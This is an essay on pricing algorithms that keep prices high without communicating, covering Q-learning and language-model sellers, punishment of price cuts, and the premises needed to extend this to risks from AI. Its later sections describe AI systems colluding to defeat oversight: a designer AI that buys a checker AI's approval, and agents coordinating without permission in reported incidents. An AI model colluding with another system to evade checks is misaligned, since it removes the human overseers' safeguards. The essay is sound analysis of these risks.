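# Pricing algorithms that collude without communicating, and what they show about coordination among AI systems

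## How pricing games work and what counts as collusion

A pricing agent is a program that repeatedly sets a seller's price by itself. Airlines, petrol stations and online shops use such programs. For roughly ten years, economists and competition authorities have worried that when several of these programs compete in the same market, they might jointly keep prices high without being told to and without communicating with each other.

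The standard example of pricing algorithms colluding without communicating comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market with two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Each seller used its own program, designed only to maximize that seller's profit. The program had access to both sellers' prices from the previous period but had no other channel to its rival. Ordinary competition in this market leads to a price of about 1.47. The programs almost always ended up charging more than that, and when both settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78.

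If this generalises, it matters beyond consumer prices, because people are starting to let AI systems bid, buy and negotiate for them. The usual way to catch a conspiracy is to look for the conversation in which the parties agreed to it, but two systems can reach an arrangement just by watching each other's moves. Some people also ask whether capable AI systems might coordinate in the same way against human interests generally, including those of their own users. A price of 1.78 can't establish that much larger claim by itself, and how far it supports the claim depends largely on why the price stayed up.

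### One market in numbers

Most of the experiments use the same kind of small market. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In every period they post their prices at the same moment, consumers choose, profits arrive, and the game starts again. Each consumer buys from seller 1, buys from seller 2, or buys nothing. Economists call the rule that divides the consumers logit demand, and for seller 1 it reads:

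q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / ( exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

Here q₁ is the share of consumers who buy from seller 1, p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures differentiation, meaning how far the two products differ in buyers' eyes. When μ is close to zero the products are perfect substitutes and the slightest price difference moves everybody. A larger μ means that some buyers stay with a favourite that costs a little more. Profit is the margin times the share, where c is the cost of a unit:

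π₁ = (p₁ − c) × q₁

The standard values are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1. Calvano and colleagues chose them, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, kept them when they used language models as the sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) tests three types of pricing algorithm with the same demand model, and Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call that model the standard benchmark of the field. Sharing a model makes results easy to compare across papers, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from one imaginary market.

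Suppose both sellers charge 1.92. If seller 1 considers only its profit in the coming period, its best price is 1.66. Seller 2's best response to 1.66 is 1.55, seller 1's best response to that is 1.51, and the cuts get smaller until the price settles at 1.47. At that price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price, so 1.47 is the competitive price, or Nash price, of the game played once.

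The same figure comes out of a short calculation. A seller that raises its price a little earns more from each buyer who stays and loses the whole margin on each buyer who leaves. The two effects balance when

p − c = μ / (1 − q)

When both sellers charge the same price, the equation holds at p = 1.473, where each serves 47 percent of consumers and earns 0.223. This competitive price is already 47 percent above cost, because a seller can charge more than cost and still keep buyers who prefer its product.

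If one owner holds both products, some of the buyers who abandon the first product move to the second, and the owner keeps them. The owner loses only those who stop buying altogether, so the balance becomes p − c = μ / (1 − 2q). That gives a monopoly price of about 1.92 and a profit of 0.337 on each product. This price is finite because buyers can choose to buy nothing. Nisan and Zerah show that without that option the monopoly price would have no upper limit, while the competitive price would be c + 2μ, or 1.50 with these values.

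| Situation | Price, seller 1 | Price, seller 2 | Profit, seller 1 | Profit, seller 2 | Consumers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27% |
| Seller 1 makes its best one-period cut | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16% |

Moving from competition to monopoly raises the price by 31 percent and drives about a fifth of all consumers out of the market.

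### Why a seller might leave a high price alone

The last row of the table shows the incentive to undercut. By cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66, a seller raises its profit for the period by 22 percent, to 0.412, and reduces its rival's profit by two fifths. The high price would not survive if the game ended there, but the game continues and the rival can respond.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out the standard reasoning for the European Commission's competition department. It turns on the discount factor δ, the weight that a seller puts on profit one period ahead. At δ = 0.95, a euro in the next period is worth 95 cents now. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, and each expects any cut to bring competitive pricing for ever after. A seller that keeps its price earns 0.3375 in every period, a stream worth

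0.3375 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 0.3375 / (1 − δ)

A seller that cuts earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every later period, which is worth

0.4117 + 0.2229 × δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the price pays at least as well as cutting it when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues give the threshold as "about 40 percent". Their simulated sellers were far more patient, with a δ of 0.95 in the main runs. At that value, keeping the price is worth 6.75 and cutting it is worth 4.65. A much milder punishment would also make cutting unprofitable. If the sellers charge the competitive price for a single period and then return to 1.92, the cutter loses 0.95 × 0.1146, or 0.109, which is more than the 0.074 it gained.

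By Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, a discount factor (δ) of 0.39 corresponds to an interest rate of roughly 150 percent per period. No real firm is nearly that impatient when a period is an hour or a day, so impatience would hardly stop sellers in this market from charging the monopoly price.

In Ivaldi and colleagues' example of two sellers with identical goods, the threshold is 1/2. A tiny price cut there captures every buyer and doubles the cutter's profit. With logit demand, fewer buyers switch in response to a price cut, so the cut gains less. The punishment is also milder, because differentiated sellers still make money when they compete. Ivaldi and colleagues call the net effect of this kind of differentiation ambiguous in general. With the standard values, differentiation makes a high price easier to sustain.

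The punisher must also want to carry out the punishment. Returning to the competitive price meets this condition, because if the rival charges 1.47, a firm's own best price is also 1.47. A firm needs a stronger reason to wage a harsher price war, because the war costs it money while it lasts.

This shows that firms can sustain a high price, but not whether they will reach one. Charging 1.47 forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many of the prices between that and the high price. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which of them an industry will reach. Human managers could agree on a price illegally. Programs that cannot communicate have to find a high price by chance or by reasoning, and researchers run simulations to see whether they do.

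To meet the deterrence condition, agents must remember past prices, or they cannot punish, and must value future profits, or punishment cannot deter them. Nisan and Zerah study learners that lack this foresight and drop any price that has nearly always earned less, in the same period, than some other price. They prove that two such learners end up close to the competitive price in this market. The learners never discover that holding a price that looks worse today could earn more later, and Nisan and Zerah compare them to children who fail the marshmallow test of delayed gratification. They regard this as the main limit on their result, because "sufficiently clever" agents could wait, and so could collude.

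### Profit gain

Experimenters usually report how far a pair of agents got with a single number, the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller once the agents' behavior has settled, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. Sellers that average 0.30 in the standard duopoly have a profit gain of (0.30 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues found profit gains between 0.70 and 0.90 across the learning settings they tried, or profits of roughly 0.303 to 0.326.

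Profit gain overstates how far prices have risen toward the monopoly level, because profit climbs steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. Two sellers at 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, have a profit gain of 0.71. Small values can also result from the set-up. In the main runs, the programs chose from a list of 15 prices that did not include the exact competitive price. If both programs chose the next price up, 1.51, they would show a profit gain of about 0.12 from rounding alone.

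### High prices, tacit collusion and agreements

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive price, whatever its cause. It can result from a mistake. For example, software that ignores rivals when it estimates demand can underestimate how many buyers a higher price will drive away, and so charge too much. Calvano and colleagues point to an older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which sellers chose quantities and lower output led to higher prices. Programs with no memory and no regard for the future held output down even more than far-sighted programs with a memory did. The threat of punishment cannot explain this, because those programs could not remember what rivals had done and gave no weight to future losses.

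Tacit collusion is narrower than high pricing in general. Sellers keep prices high, without needing to communicate, because each expects that if it cut its price, the others would respond with low prices and make the cut unprofitable. A researcher who controls the pricing programs can test for this by forcing one to cut its price, letting the other respond, and working out whether the cut lost money over time. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that any claim of collusion should rest on this test. They complain that machine-learning researchers often call any high price collusion. Of the nine pricing studies in their summary table, three never forced a price cut.

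Other researchers deliberately use "collusion" more broadly. Fish and colleagues count as algorithmic collusion any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the term for outcomes alone. The broad sense may be the one that matters to consumers, who are overcharged either way, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the high price will last. Calvano and colleagues reason that firms would soon get rid of programs that optimise badly, whereas no firm has a reason to change anything when the high price is each program's best available choice. On this reasoning, only the second kind should trouble the authorities for long. That seems a little too quick, because a firm judges its software by the profit it brings in, and two badly tuned programs that keep each other's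 prices high may both look successful.

Whether firms have an explicit agreement depends on what they communicated to each other, so it can't be determined from the price alone. Managers who meet and fix a price of 1.92 have made an agreement even if both break it the next day, while two sellers who have never been in contact can hold the price at 1.92 for years without one. Competition law in the United States and the European Union depends on whether firms made an agreement. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) therefore concludes that programs which collude with no human intervention do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes a corresponding gap in Article 101 of the EU treaty. According to Calvano and colleagues, the law has been lenient towards tacit collusion partly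 because people thought human sellers could hardly manage it without talking, and partly because a proper remedy is hard to devise.

### Two kinds of pricing agent

The older experiments use table-based learners, mostly of a type called Q-learning. In the standard duopoly, the table has a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the sellers may have charged in the last period and a column for each of the 15 prices on offer. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of that choice's long-run value. The program starts with no knowledge of the market and improves these estimates by trial and error. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' pairs of programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, though a computer can run a session in seconds. Researchers like these learners because they can read the whole strategy in the table, including what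 the program would do in situations that never came up. Their relevance to actual pricing is less certain, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread there.

Language-model agents are newer. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. To make it a pricing agent, somebody gives it a task in ordinary words, a record of past prices and profits, and the power to set the next price. Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-run profit, with no hint about punishing rivals, and ran them for 300 periods. The agents didn't need long training in the market because the models had already learned a good deal. When asked, even agents whose instructions didn't mention this answered that undercutting a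 competitor usually increases sales. But a language model has no table that researchers can read to find its strategy. They have to infer it from the prices and from the model's written reasoning, which may not be what actually moved the price. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

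## Three readings of the pricing evidence

To get from high prices in a simulated market to a general danger from capable AI systems, a person has to accept five premises:

1. Separate learners reach a joint outcome that costs other people something.
2. They reach it by strategy and not by accident. In the pricing case, that means tacit collusion.
3. The outcome survives when the agents differ from one another and when there are more of them.
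4. It grows, or at least persists, as the agents become more capable.
5. It extends from prices to action against the humans whom the agents serve or live among.

Concern about consumer prices requires only that premise 1 holds in a real market. Premises 2 to 4 matter for predicting beyond the cases already tested. Premise 5 is a bigger leap, because in the simulations each program earns money at customers' expense, as its owner wanted.

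### The warning reading

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, comes closest to making the whole argument. It sorts the failures of groups of AI systems by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), and agents with different goals may fight (conflict). Collusion is "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", with markets as the standard example. The report cites Calvano and colleagues and several other pricing studies as evidence that pricing algorithms may sometimes learn to collude. No developer has to intend this, since the programs "might learn that colluding is a profitable strategy".

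Collusion matters for safety because many plans for controlling AI rely on one system to check another. In adversarial training, one system searches for inputs that make another misbehave. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people supervise work they can't judge unaided. Neither method works if the checker colludes with the system it checks. Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may not be enough if advanced systems learn to collude without our knowledge.

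Hammond and colleagues cite the pricing studies but do little to connect them to the larger danger. In the introduction, they cite Calvano and colleagues' paper as one of five sources for the claim that groups of agents could "combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals". The two simulated sellers in that paper developed no new goals and kept the ones their designers had given them. The report's definition of collusion also covers agents that already share a goal, as long as people would prefer that they didn't cooperate. It therefore applies both to the sellers, which have to overcome an incentive to undercut each other, and to AI systems that hide each other's misconduct, which may have no such incentive. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most work on AI collusion is speculative or comes from simple settings. They expect the risk in markets to increase because firms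 have strong financial reasons to deploy more advanced systems there. That forecast is about deployment, whereas premise 4 is about how the advanced systems would behave.

Hammond and colleagues also describe a way of coordinating without threats. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate. This can work even in a game played only once, where no one can be punished later. They discuss it as a way for AI systems to avoid conflict and don't apply it to prices, but two sellers running the same language model could presumably reason the same way about a price cut. If they did, a researcher who forced one of them to cut its price might see no retaliation and wrongly conclude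 that the sellers weren't coordinating.

Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) depends entirely on reasoning about other minds. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and sees a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the twenty cooperate with one another and leave humans out. He argues that humans can't join because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

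His example is a human who asks one AI to design nanotechnology and a different AI to check the design. The designer's hidden goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer doesn't know the checker's goal, but it can still commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that the commitment is binding, it does better by approving the design, and the human's safeguard fails. The two systems can cooperate this way without shared goals or a long history of play.

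Yudkowsky says that the need to verify such a commitment "excludes human-level intelligences", so it certainly excludes a pricing algorithm that is a table of 3,375 numbers. He also argues that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems. He cites no pricing study in his points about coordination, and it is hard to see how one could strengthen them. His argument would be just as strong if every simulated duopoly had settled at the competitive price of 1.47, so prices of 1.78 are at most weak evidence for it.

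*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) cites no pricing study either, and prices in its main story fall rather than rise. Companies automate their management to avoid falling behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, but also sell people a wealth of goods "at very low prices". Antitrust law targets harm to consumers, so these low prices give the authorities no case. Over time the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

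This outcome comes from what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, not from any single company or program. Such a process continues whichever agent carries out each step, so aligning or shutting down one AI system wouldn't stop it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, commented as tkgilbert that the structure of the whole market explains such failures better than the behaviour of particular firms.

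Critch and the pricing studies share premise 1, a joint outcome that harms others and that no single agent brings about. But in his story competition causes the harm, and one of his remedies is to reduce competitive pressure. Only a faster version of the story contains anything like a cartel. In that version, three automated organisations explicitly agree to divide the Earth and the space above it between them to avoid conflict, whereas the pricing programs have no explicit agreement. We can't fairly list him among people who infer danger from collusive prices.

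Anderson (2026), writing for the same foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the threats Hammond's group warned about have since occurred: "We've now seen these threat models actually realised." His evidence comes from security incidents rather than the pricing studies. In some of these incidents, AI agents coordinated without permission. Some of those agents left messages for one another, so the incidents are better evidence about whether agents will act together against people's wishes than about whether they can do so without communicating.

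### The artefact reading

On a second view, the high prices are mostly a by-product of the learning method. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel take this view of Q-learning in *Artificial Collusion*. They accept that Q-learning programs can learn to collude in the full sense, but only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". A firm would not keep software that priced badly for decades before finding a profitable arrangement.

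Den Boer and colleagues also argue that the experiments build in a great deal of coordination from the start. Both sellers commit to the same algorithm, begin at the same moment, use the same settings and choose from the same list of prices. Neither switches, even though another pricing rule would do better. This much matching, they write, "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". If they are right, firms would still have to communicate when choosing their software, before the programs set any prices, and the authorities could look for evidence of that communication. Firms might also end up with the same program because they buy from the same supplier, although that would not readily explain a common starting date.

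They don't claim to have shown that pricing software is harmless, and they say it "remains to be seen" whether programs that collude by themselves threaten competition. They conclude that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing software, except software that people use to run a cartel or deliberately write to collude.

The bolder version reverses premise 4. An article on PYMNTS, a business news site, reviews the academic literature and reports that high prices frequently come from "limitations in algorithm design", while more sophisticated algorithms often learn to compete better. If that holds generally, greater capability would fix the problem, and anyone who extrapolates from today's pricing programs to predict more collusion among future AI systems has the direction wrong.

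However, even a patient seller that understood the standard duopoly perfectly would have no reason to undercut the monopoly price if it expected its rival to punish any cut. So if Q-learning programs overcharge by mistake, premise 2 is false for them, but it could still be true of better programs.

### The narrow reading

One can also accept that the agents really collude in the laboratory but doubt that they would do so outside it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) take this position on language-model sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They point out that studies usually match identical or nearly identical agents, while "real deployments are messier" because firms use different models, instructions and data, and update them on different schedules. They argue that collusion is fragile when agents differ in these ways.

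Part of their argument is theoretical, and the standard duopoly can illustrate it. The high price lasts only if both sellers prefer it to a quick gain from undercutting, so it depends on the less patient seller. For a seller with a discount factor of 0.30, below the threshold of 0.39, holding the monopoly price would be worth 0.48 and cutting it would be worth 0.51, even if the cut brought competitive pricing forever, so this seller cuts its price however patient its rival is.

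By the same arithmetic, undercutting a joint price of 1.60 gains very little and the threshold falls to about 0.10, so the impatient seller would keep to that price. The difference in patience therefore rules out the monopoly price here but doesn't force the sellers down to 1.47.

Keppo and colleagues make a similar point about information. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when the rival has cut them, so its threat to punish is less effective. They tested several kinds of differences between agents and don't claim that all of them have this effect.

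Among writers on AI safety, Eric Drexler makes the best-developed case of this sort. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates an argument from his earlier technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI", and lists six conditions that help collusion, each with an opposite that disrupts it. He cites no pricing study, but his conditions are easy to check against the market that most of those studies use.

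| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | In the standard pricing duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Two sellers: helps |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector spoils it | One undercutter spoils the high price: disrupts |
| Similar agents | Diverse agents, some with opposed aims | Usually the same program on both sides: helps |
| Free communication | Few and restricted channels | No channel apart from prices: disrupts |
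| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, limited visibility | Constant repetition, past prices in full view: helps |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No such shared knowledge | Table-based learners know nothing about their situation: disrupts |

The simulated sellers kept prices high with only half of the conditions that help collusion. They evidently did not need free communication or common knowledge, but small numbers, similarity and repeated interaction may well have been necessary, as a follower of Drexler would expect.

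He proposes building AI systems under the listed conditions that disrupt collusion. Several different systems would compete to propose answers or plans, and several others would look for faults, any one of which could expose a deception. Designers would restrict what each system can send to the others. They would also use fixed models with no memory of earlier rounds, so the systems would have no basis for tacit collusion.

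Yudkowsky's staple-maker and paperclip-maker, though, want different things and don't need memory to cooperate. Diversity and single decisions would not stop them if each could work out the other's commitments. Drexler has to rely on the restricted channels and the lack of shared knowledge to prevent that. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a sufficiently capable system could overcome such restrictions. Pricing games can't settle this, because the sellers see each other's every move. At most, Drexler shows that careful designers could make collusion very difficult. Firms that buy pricing software don't have to design their market that way, and they may earn more if they don't.

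### Who denies which premise

| Premise | Warning reading | Artefact reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint outcome that costs others | Accepts | Accepts in simulations, doubts in practice | Accepts in small, matched markets |
| 2. Strategy, not accident | Accepts | **Denies** | Accepts or leaves open |
| 3. Survives differences and numbers | Accepts | Doubts | **Denies** |
| 4. Grows or persists with capability | Accepts | **Denies** in its bolder version | Leaves open |
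| 5. Extends to action against humans | Accepts | Does not get this far | **Denies** |

Individual authors don't fit these columns exactly. Den Boer and colleagues base part of their argument on how closely the sellers must match, which is an objection to premise 3, and they don't say that better algorithms would compete harder. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the models arrive at high prices. They think the price itself is what matters for competition policy, so they don't need premise 2. Critch doesn't need it either, since his process requires no strategist. Drexler would deny premises 3 and 5 only for systems that people have designed with collusion in mind, and he rejects the idea that superintelligence makes collusion inevitable.

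Premise 5 has the weakest connection to the pricing evidence. Yudkowsky and Critch each argue for a version of it without that evidence. Hammond and colleagues use the evidence, but they connect it to the premise mainly through a citation and a broad definition. If the pricing results turned out to be worthless, only Hammond and colleagues' argument would be weaker.

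## Evidence that Q-learning sellers learn to punish price cuts

Premise 2 is that the sellers reach their high prices by strategy and not by accident. The best evidence comes from Q-learning programs, because a researcher can stop two of them once they have finished learning, change one seller's price by hand and watch how both respond. Economists have run versions of this test in three kinds of simulated market. In each, the other seller competed harder for a while and then let up.

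### How a Q-learning seller learns

Each of the 225 rows in a Q-learning seller's table represents a state (the pair of prices charged last period), and each of the 15 columns represents a price the seller could charge now. The number in a cell, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges price a in state s and the best available price in every period after that.

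After each period the program corrects a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, and s′ is the new state, made up of the two prices just charged. max Q(s′, a′) is the largest number in the row for s′, which is the best the program expects to do from there. The discount factor δ is 0.95, as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new value in square brackets replaces the old estimate. Calvano and colleagues used 0.15 in the runs they examined most closely.

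Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. If they carry on, each earns 0.322 a period for ever, which is worth 0.322 / 0.05, or 6.44. Suppose also that one program's table rates a cut to 1.62 slightly higher, at 6.47, so the program cuts. Its profit for the period rises to 0.353. The new state is the pair (1.62, 1.78), and let the best number in that row be 6.15. The program then computes

0.85 × 6.47 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 6.15) = 6.43

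The next time both prices stand at 1.78, the table will rate the cut at 6.43, and the program will leave its price alone.

The cut earned more that period, but its estimate still fell because it led to a state with low estimates. The estimates in a row like (1.62, 1.78) fall if the rival tends to charge low prices after a cut. So a program can learn that cutting doesn't pay, although nothing in its code refers to a rival, a threat or an agreement.

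A program that always took the best-looking price would never find out what the others yield, so the designers make it explore. In period t it ignores its table and picks a price at random with probability

ε = exp(−βt)

where β sets how fast exploration fades. Calvano and colleagues' main value for β was 0.000004. At that rate, 67 percent of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Random choices alone take the program to each cell about 20 times.

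Under certain conditions, this procedure provably leads a single learner in a stable environment to the best possible policy. Two learners have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. They might never settle on fixed policies, or they might settle on poor ones, so researchers have to check the results afterwards.

### What the programs settled on

Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates with 100 speeds of exploration and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking from about 400,000 periods when exploration was limited to several million when it was extensive.

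With the main settings, the average profit gain was 0.85. The sessions ended in quite different ways, even though the two programs were identical at the start. In 28 percent of sessions, both sellers charged the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each seller's price was constant but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly between two pairs of values.

A high profit gain doesn't show that the programs have a strategy. In Waltman and Kaymak's earlier simulation, even programs without memory kept prices high.

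Calvano and colleagues ran the same control on their sellers and got a different result. Without a memory, the sellers' profit gain was only slightly more than rounding on the price list would produce. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program without a memory has 15 cells to fill instead of 3,375 and so should learn much better. Changing the sellers' patience, δ, is a cleaner control because the table stays the same size. As δ fell, the profit gain dropped from over 0.80 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35, a little below the level at which even the threat of permanent competition can no longer sustain the monopoly price. (At still lower values the gain rose slightly, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the update rule, in which a lower δ also gives new information more weight.) So the programs charged much more when punishment could deter a price cut than when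 it couldn't, and in the latter case their prices were more or less competitive.

### Forcing a price cut

To test this directly, Calvano and colleagues waited until two programs had settled, then forced one of them to charge, for a single period, whatever price would earn it the most in that period given the rival's usual price. The rival kept using its table throughout, and the overridden program went back to using its own in the next period.

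When one seller was forced to cut its price from 1.78, the most common shared price, the other dropped its own price in the next period by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. That is more than three quarters of the way down to the competitive price. The drop was about the same whether the forced cut was large or small. The seller that had cut charged a little more than its rival instead of going straight back to 1.78, as a seller expecting retaliation might. Both prices then climbed back gradually, and in most cases the episode was over within five to seven periods.

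By the demand formula, the best one-period cut from 1.78 adds 0.031 to the seller's profit. If both sellers then charge 1.54 for one period, the seller loses 0.067 in present value, so the first round of retaliation alone costs more than the cut gained. Over the whole episode, the seller lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits, or around 0.2, which is six to eight times the initial gain. Across all sessions, the cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases.

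Economists usually illustrate tacit collusion with a harsher rule, the grim trigger, under which a single price cut leads to competitive pricing forever. Calvano and colleagues never saw their programs use it, because the programs explored while they were learning. Each kept cutting its price at random, so a pair using the grim trigger would have stayed in its first price war until more random choices happened to end it. In 92 percent of sessions, the trained programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible states.

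The prices were probably not just drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance, because even a small cut led to a much larger one. When one seller cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers charged about 1.55 in the next period. Prices that were only drifting back would have risen from 1.74 towards 1.78.

### Could either seller have done better?

A cleverer program might find a way to cheat other than a one-period price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore held one program's finished rule fixed, worked out the most profitable rule that anyone could play against it, and compared this with what the other program actually did. In about half of the sessions with the main settings, each program's behaviour at the prices they had settled on was already a best response to the other's rule, so the two rules formed a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the other half, a program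 could have earned slightly more by playing differently. The average shortfall over all sessions was 0.2 percent of profit.

Equilibria made up 67 percent of the sessions that ended in constant prices, but only 2.5 percent of those that ended in cycles of three or more periods. The sessions with these long cycles were also the least profitable. The long cycles therefore look more like a failure to coordinate than a collusive scheme.

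The programs did worse in states they would reach only if somebody interfered. Their rules were almost never best responses in all of those states, so a program that punished a cut would sometimes have earned more by punishing differently or not at all. Such a threat isn't credible by the usual standard in game theory. Credibility matters a lot between people who can reason about each other's interests, but it matters less here because a Q-learning seller reacts to its rival's past behavior, which included punishing cuts.

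### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues repeated the exercise with one feature of the market changed at a time.

| Change to the standard duopoly | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost halved | 0.76 |
| Random swings in demand, moderate | 0.80 |
| Random swings in demand, larger | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
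| Identical products | Above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Price list extended to just below cost | Above 0.60 |

Some of the drop in profit gain with three and four sellers comes from poorer learning. The table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while exploration fades at the same speed. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the profit gain rose back to nearly 0.75. The sellers still punished price cuts, generally for longer and more harshly than in the duopoly.

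The evidence for strategic behaviour was weakest when sellers entered and left the market at random. Fewer than 10 percent of those sessions ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and a price cut was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Prices nevertheless stayed well above the competitive level. Deterrence therefore leaves much of the overcharge in that market unexplained, and the artefact reading fits it better than the warning reading does.

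### Sellers that take turns

Real pricing programs rarely change their prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) let two Q-learning sellers move alternately, so each price stood for two periods and the rival could respond while it was in force. Their products were identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller got every customer. At the monopoly price of 0.50, each seller earns 0.125 a period. Sellers who take turns earn some profit even when they compete, so Klein used a competitive benchmark of 0.061 a period instead of zero.

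Each program saw only the rival's current price, and with seven possible prices its table had 49 cells. In 667 of 1,000 runs, the programs ended in what Klein counts as a collusive equilibrium, where profits were above the benchmark and each program's pricing rule was a best response to the other's. In 241 of those runs, they reached the monopoly price exactly. Klein reports that in these 241 runs, a forced price cut set off a downward spiral, and after several periods the price jumped back to 0.50. The cut left the program that made it worse off overall. These were the most successful runs, so the result may not hold for the rest.

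When Klein offered the programs 25 prices, they instead undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back up, and then the undercutting began again. In any given run, the same seller always made the jump and bore the cost of it, while the other took advantage. Almost none of these runs were equilibria, so one of the two sellers could usually have earned more by behaving differently, yet average profits remained above the competitive benchmark. The lack of equilibrium is a difficulty for premise 2 because petrol stations in several countries show a similar pattern of slow declines and sudden jumps.

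### Sellers that can't see each other's prices

A seller can punish only what it can detect, which is why secrecy should weaken collusion. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested how much. Their two sellers chose quantities of an identical product, and a single market price followed from the total:

p = d − (q₁ + q₂)

The demand level d was randomly set to 290 or 310, and the sellers never learned which. Two competing sellers would produce 100 units each, while half of a monopolist's output would be 75. Suppose a seller that produced 80 units sees a price of 130. Its rival may have produced 80 units when d was 290, or 100 units when d was 310. About a third of all possible prices were ambiguous like this.

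The programs set their output based only on last period's price, and their profit gain was still 0.76. Calzolari and colleagues ran all four combinations of poor visibility and random demand to separate their effects.

| Profit gain | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sees the rival's output | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Seller sees only the market price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Random demand alone reduced the profit gain by about 0.04, but the reduction was 0.13 when the sellers saw only the price. The difference, 0.09, is the estimated loss from hidden actions. With demand swings of up to a third, that estimate rose to 0.17 and the profit gain was 0.72, so hidden actions hindered collusion among these sellers but didn't prevent it.

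A forced increase in output again brought retaliation that faded over time. The programs remembered only one period, but they could end a price war because they adjusted their response to the last price. The lower that price, the more they produced, but they limited the increase enough for the price to recover a little each period. The next response was then milder, and after a number of periods the war ended. If they had simply retaliated in full whenever the price was low, they would have kept the price low and the war would have continued indefinitely.

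The programs also started price wars when nobody had cheated and demand was merely weak. These wars were necessary to deter cheating, because a seller could otherwise cheat and have the effects mistaken for weak demand. They are one reason why hidden actions reduce profit. The programs' behaviour also resembles the strategies that economists worked out in the 1980s for fully rational firms in the same position. This supports premise 2, since there is no particular reason to expect the same behaviour from programs that had merely learned badly.

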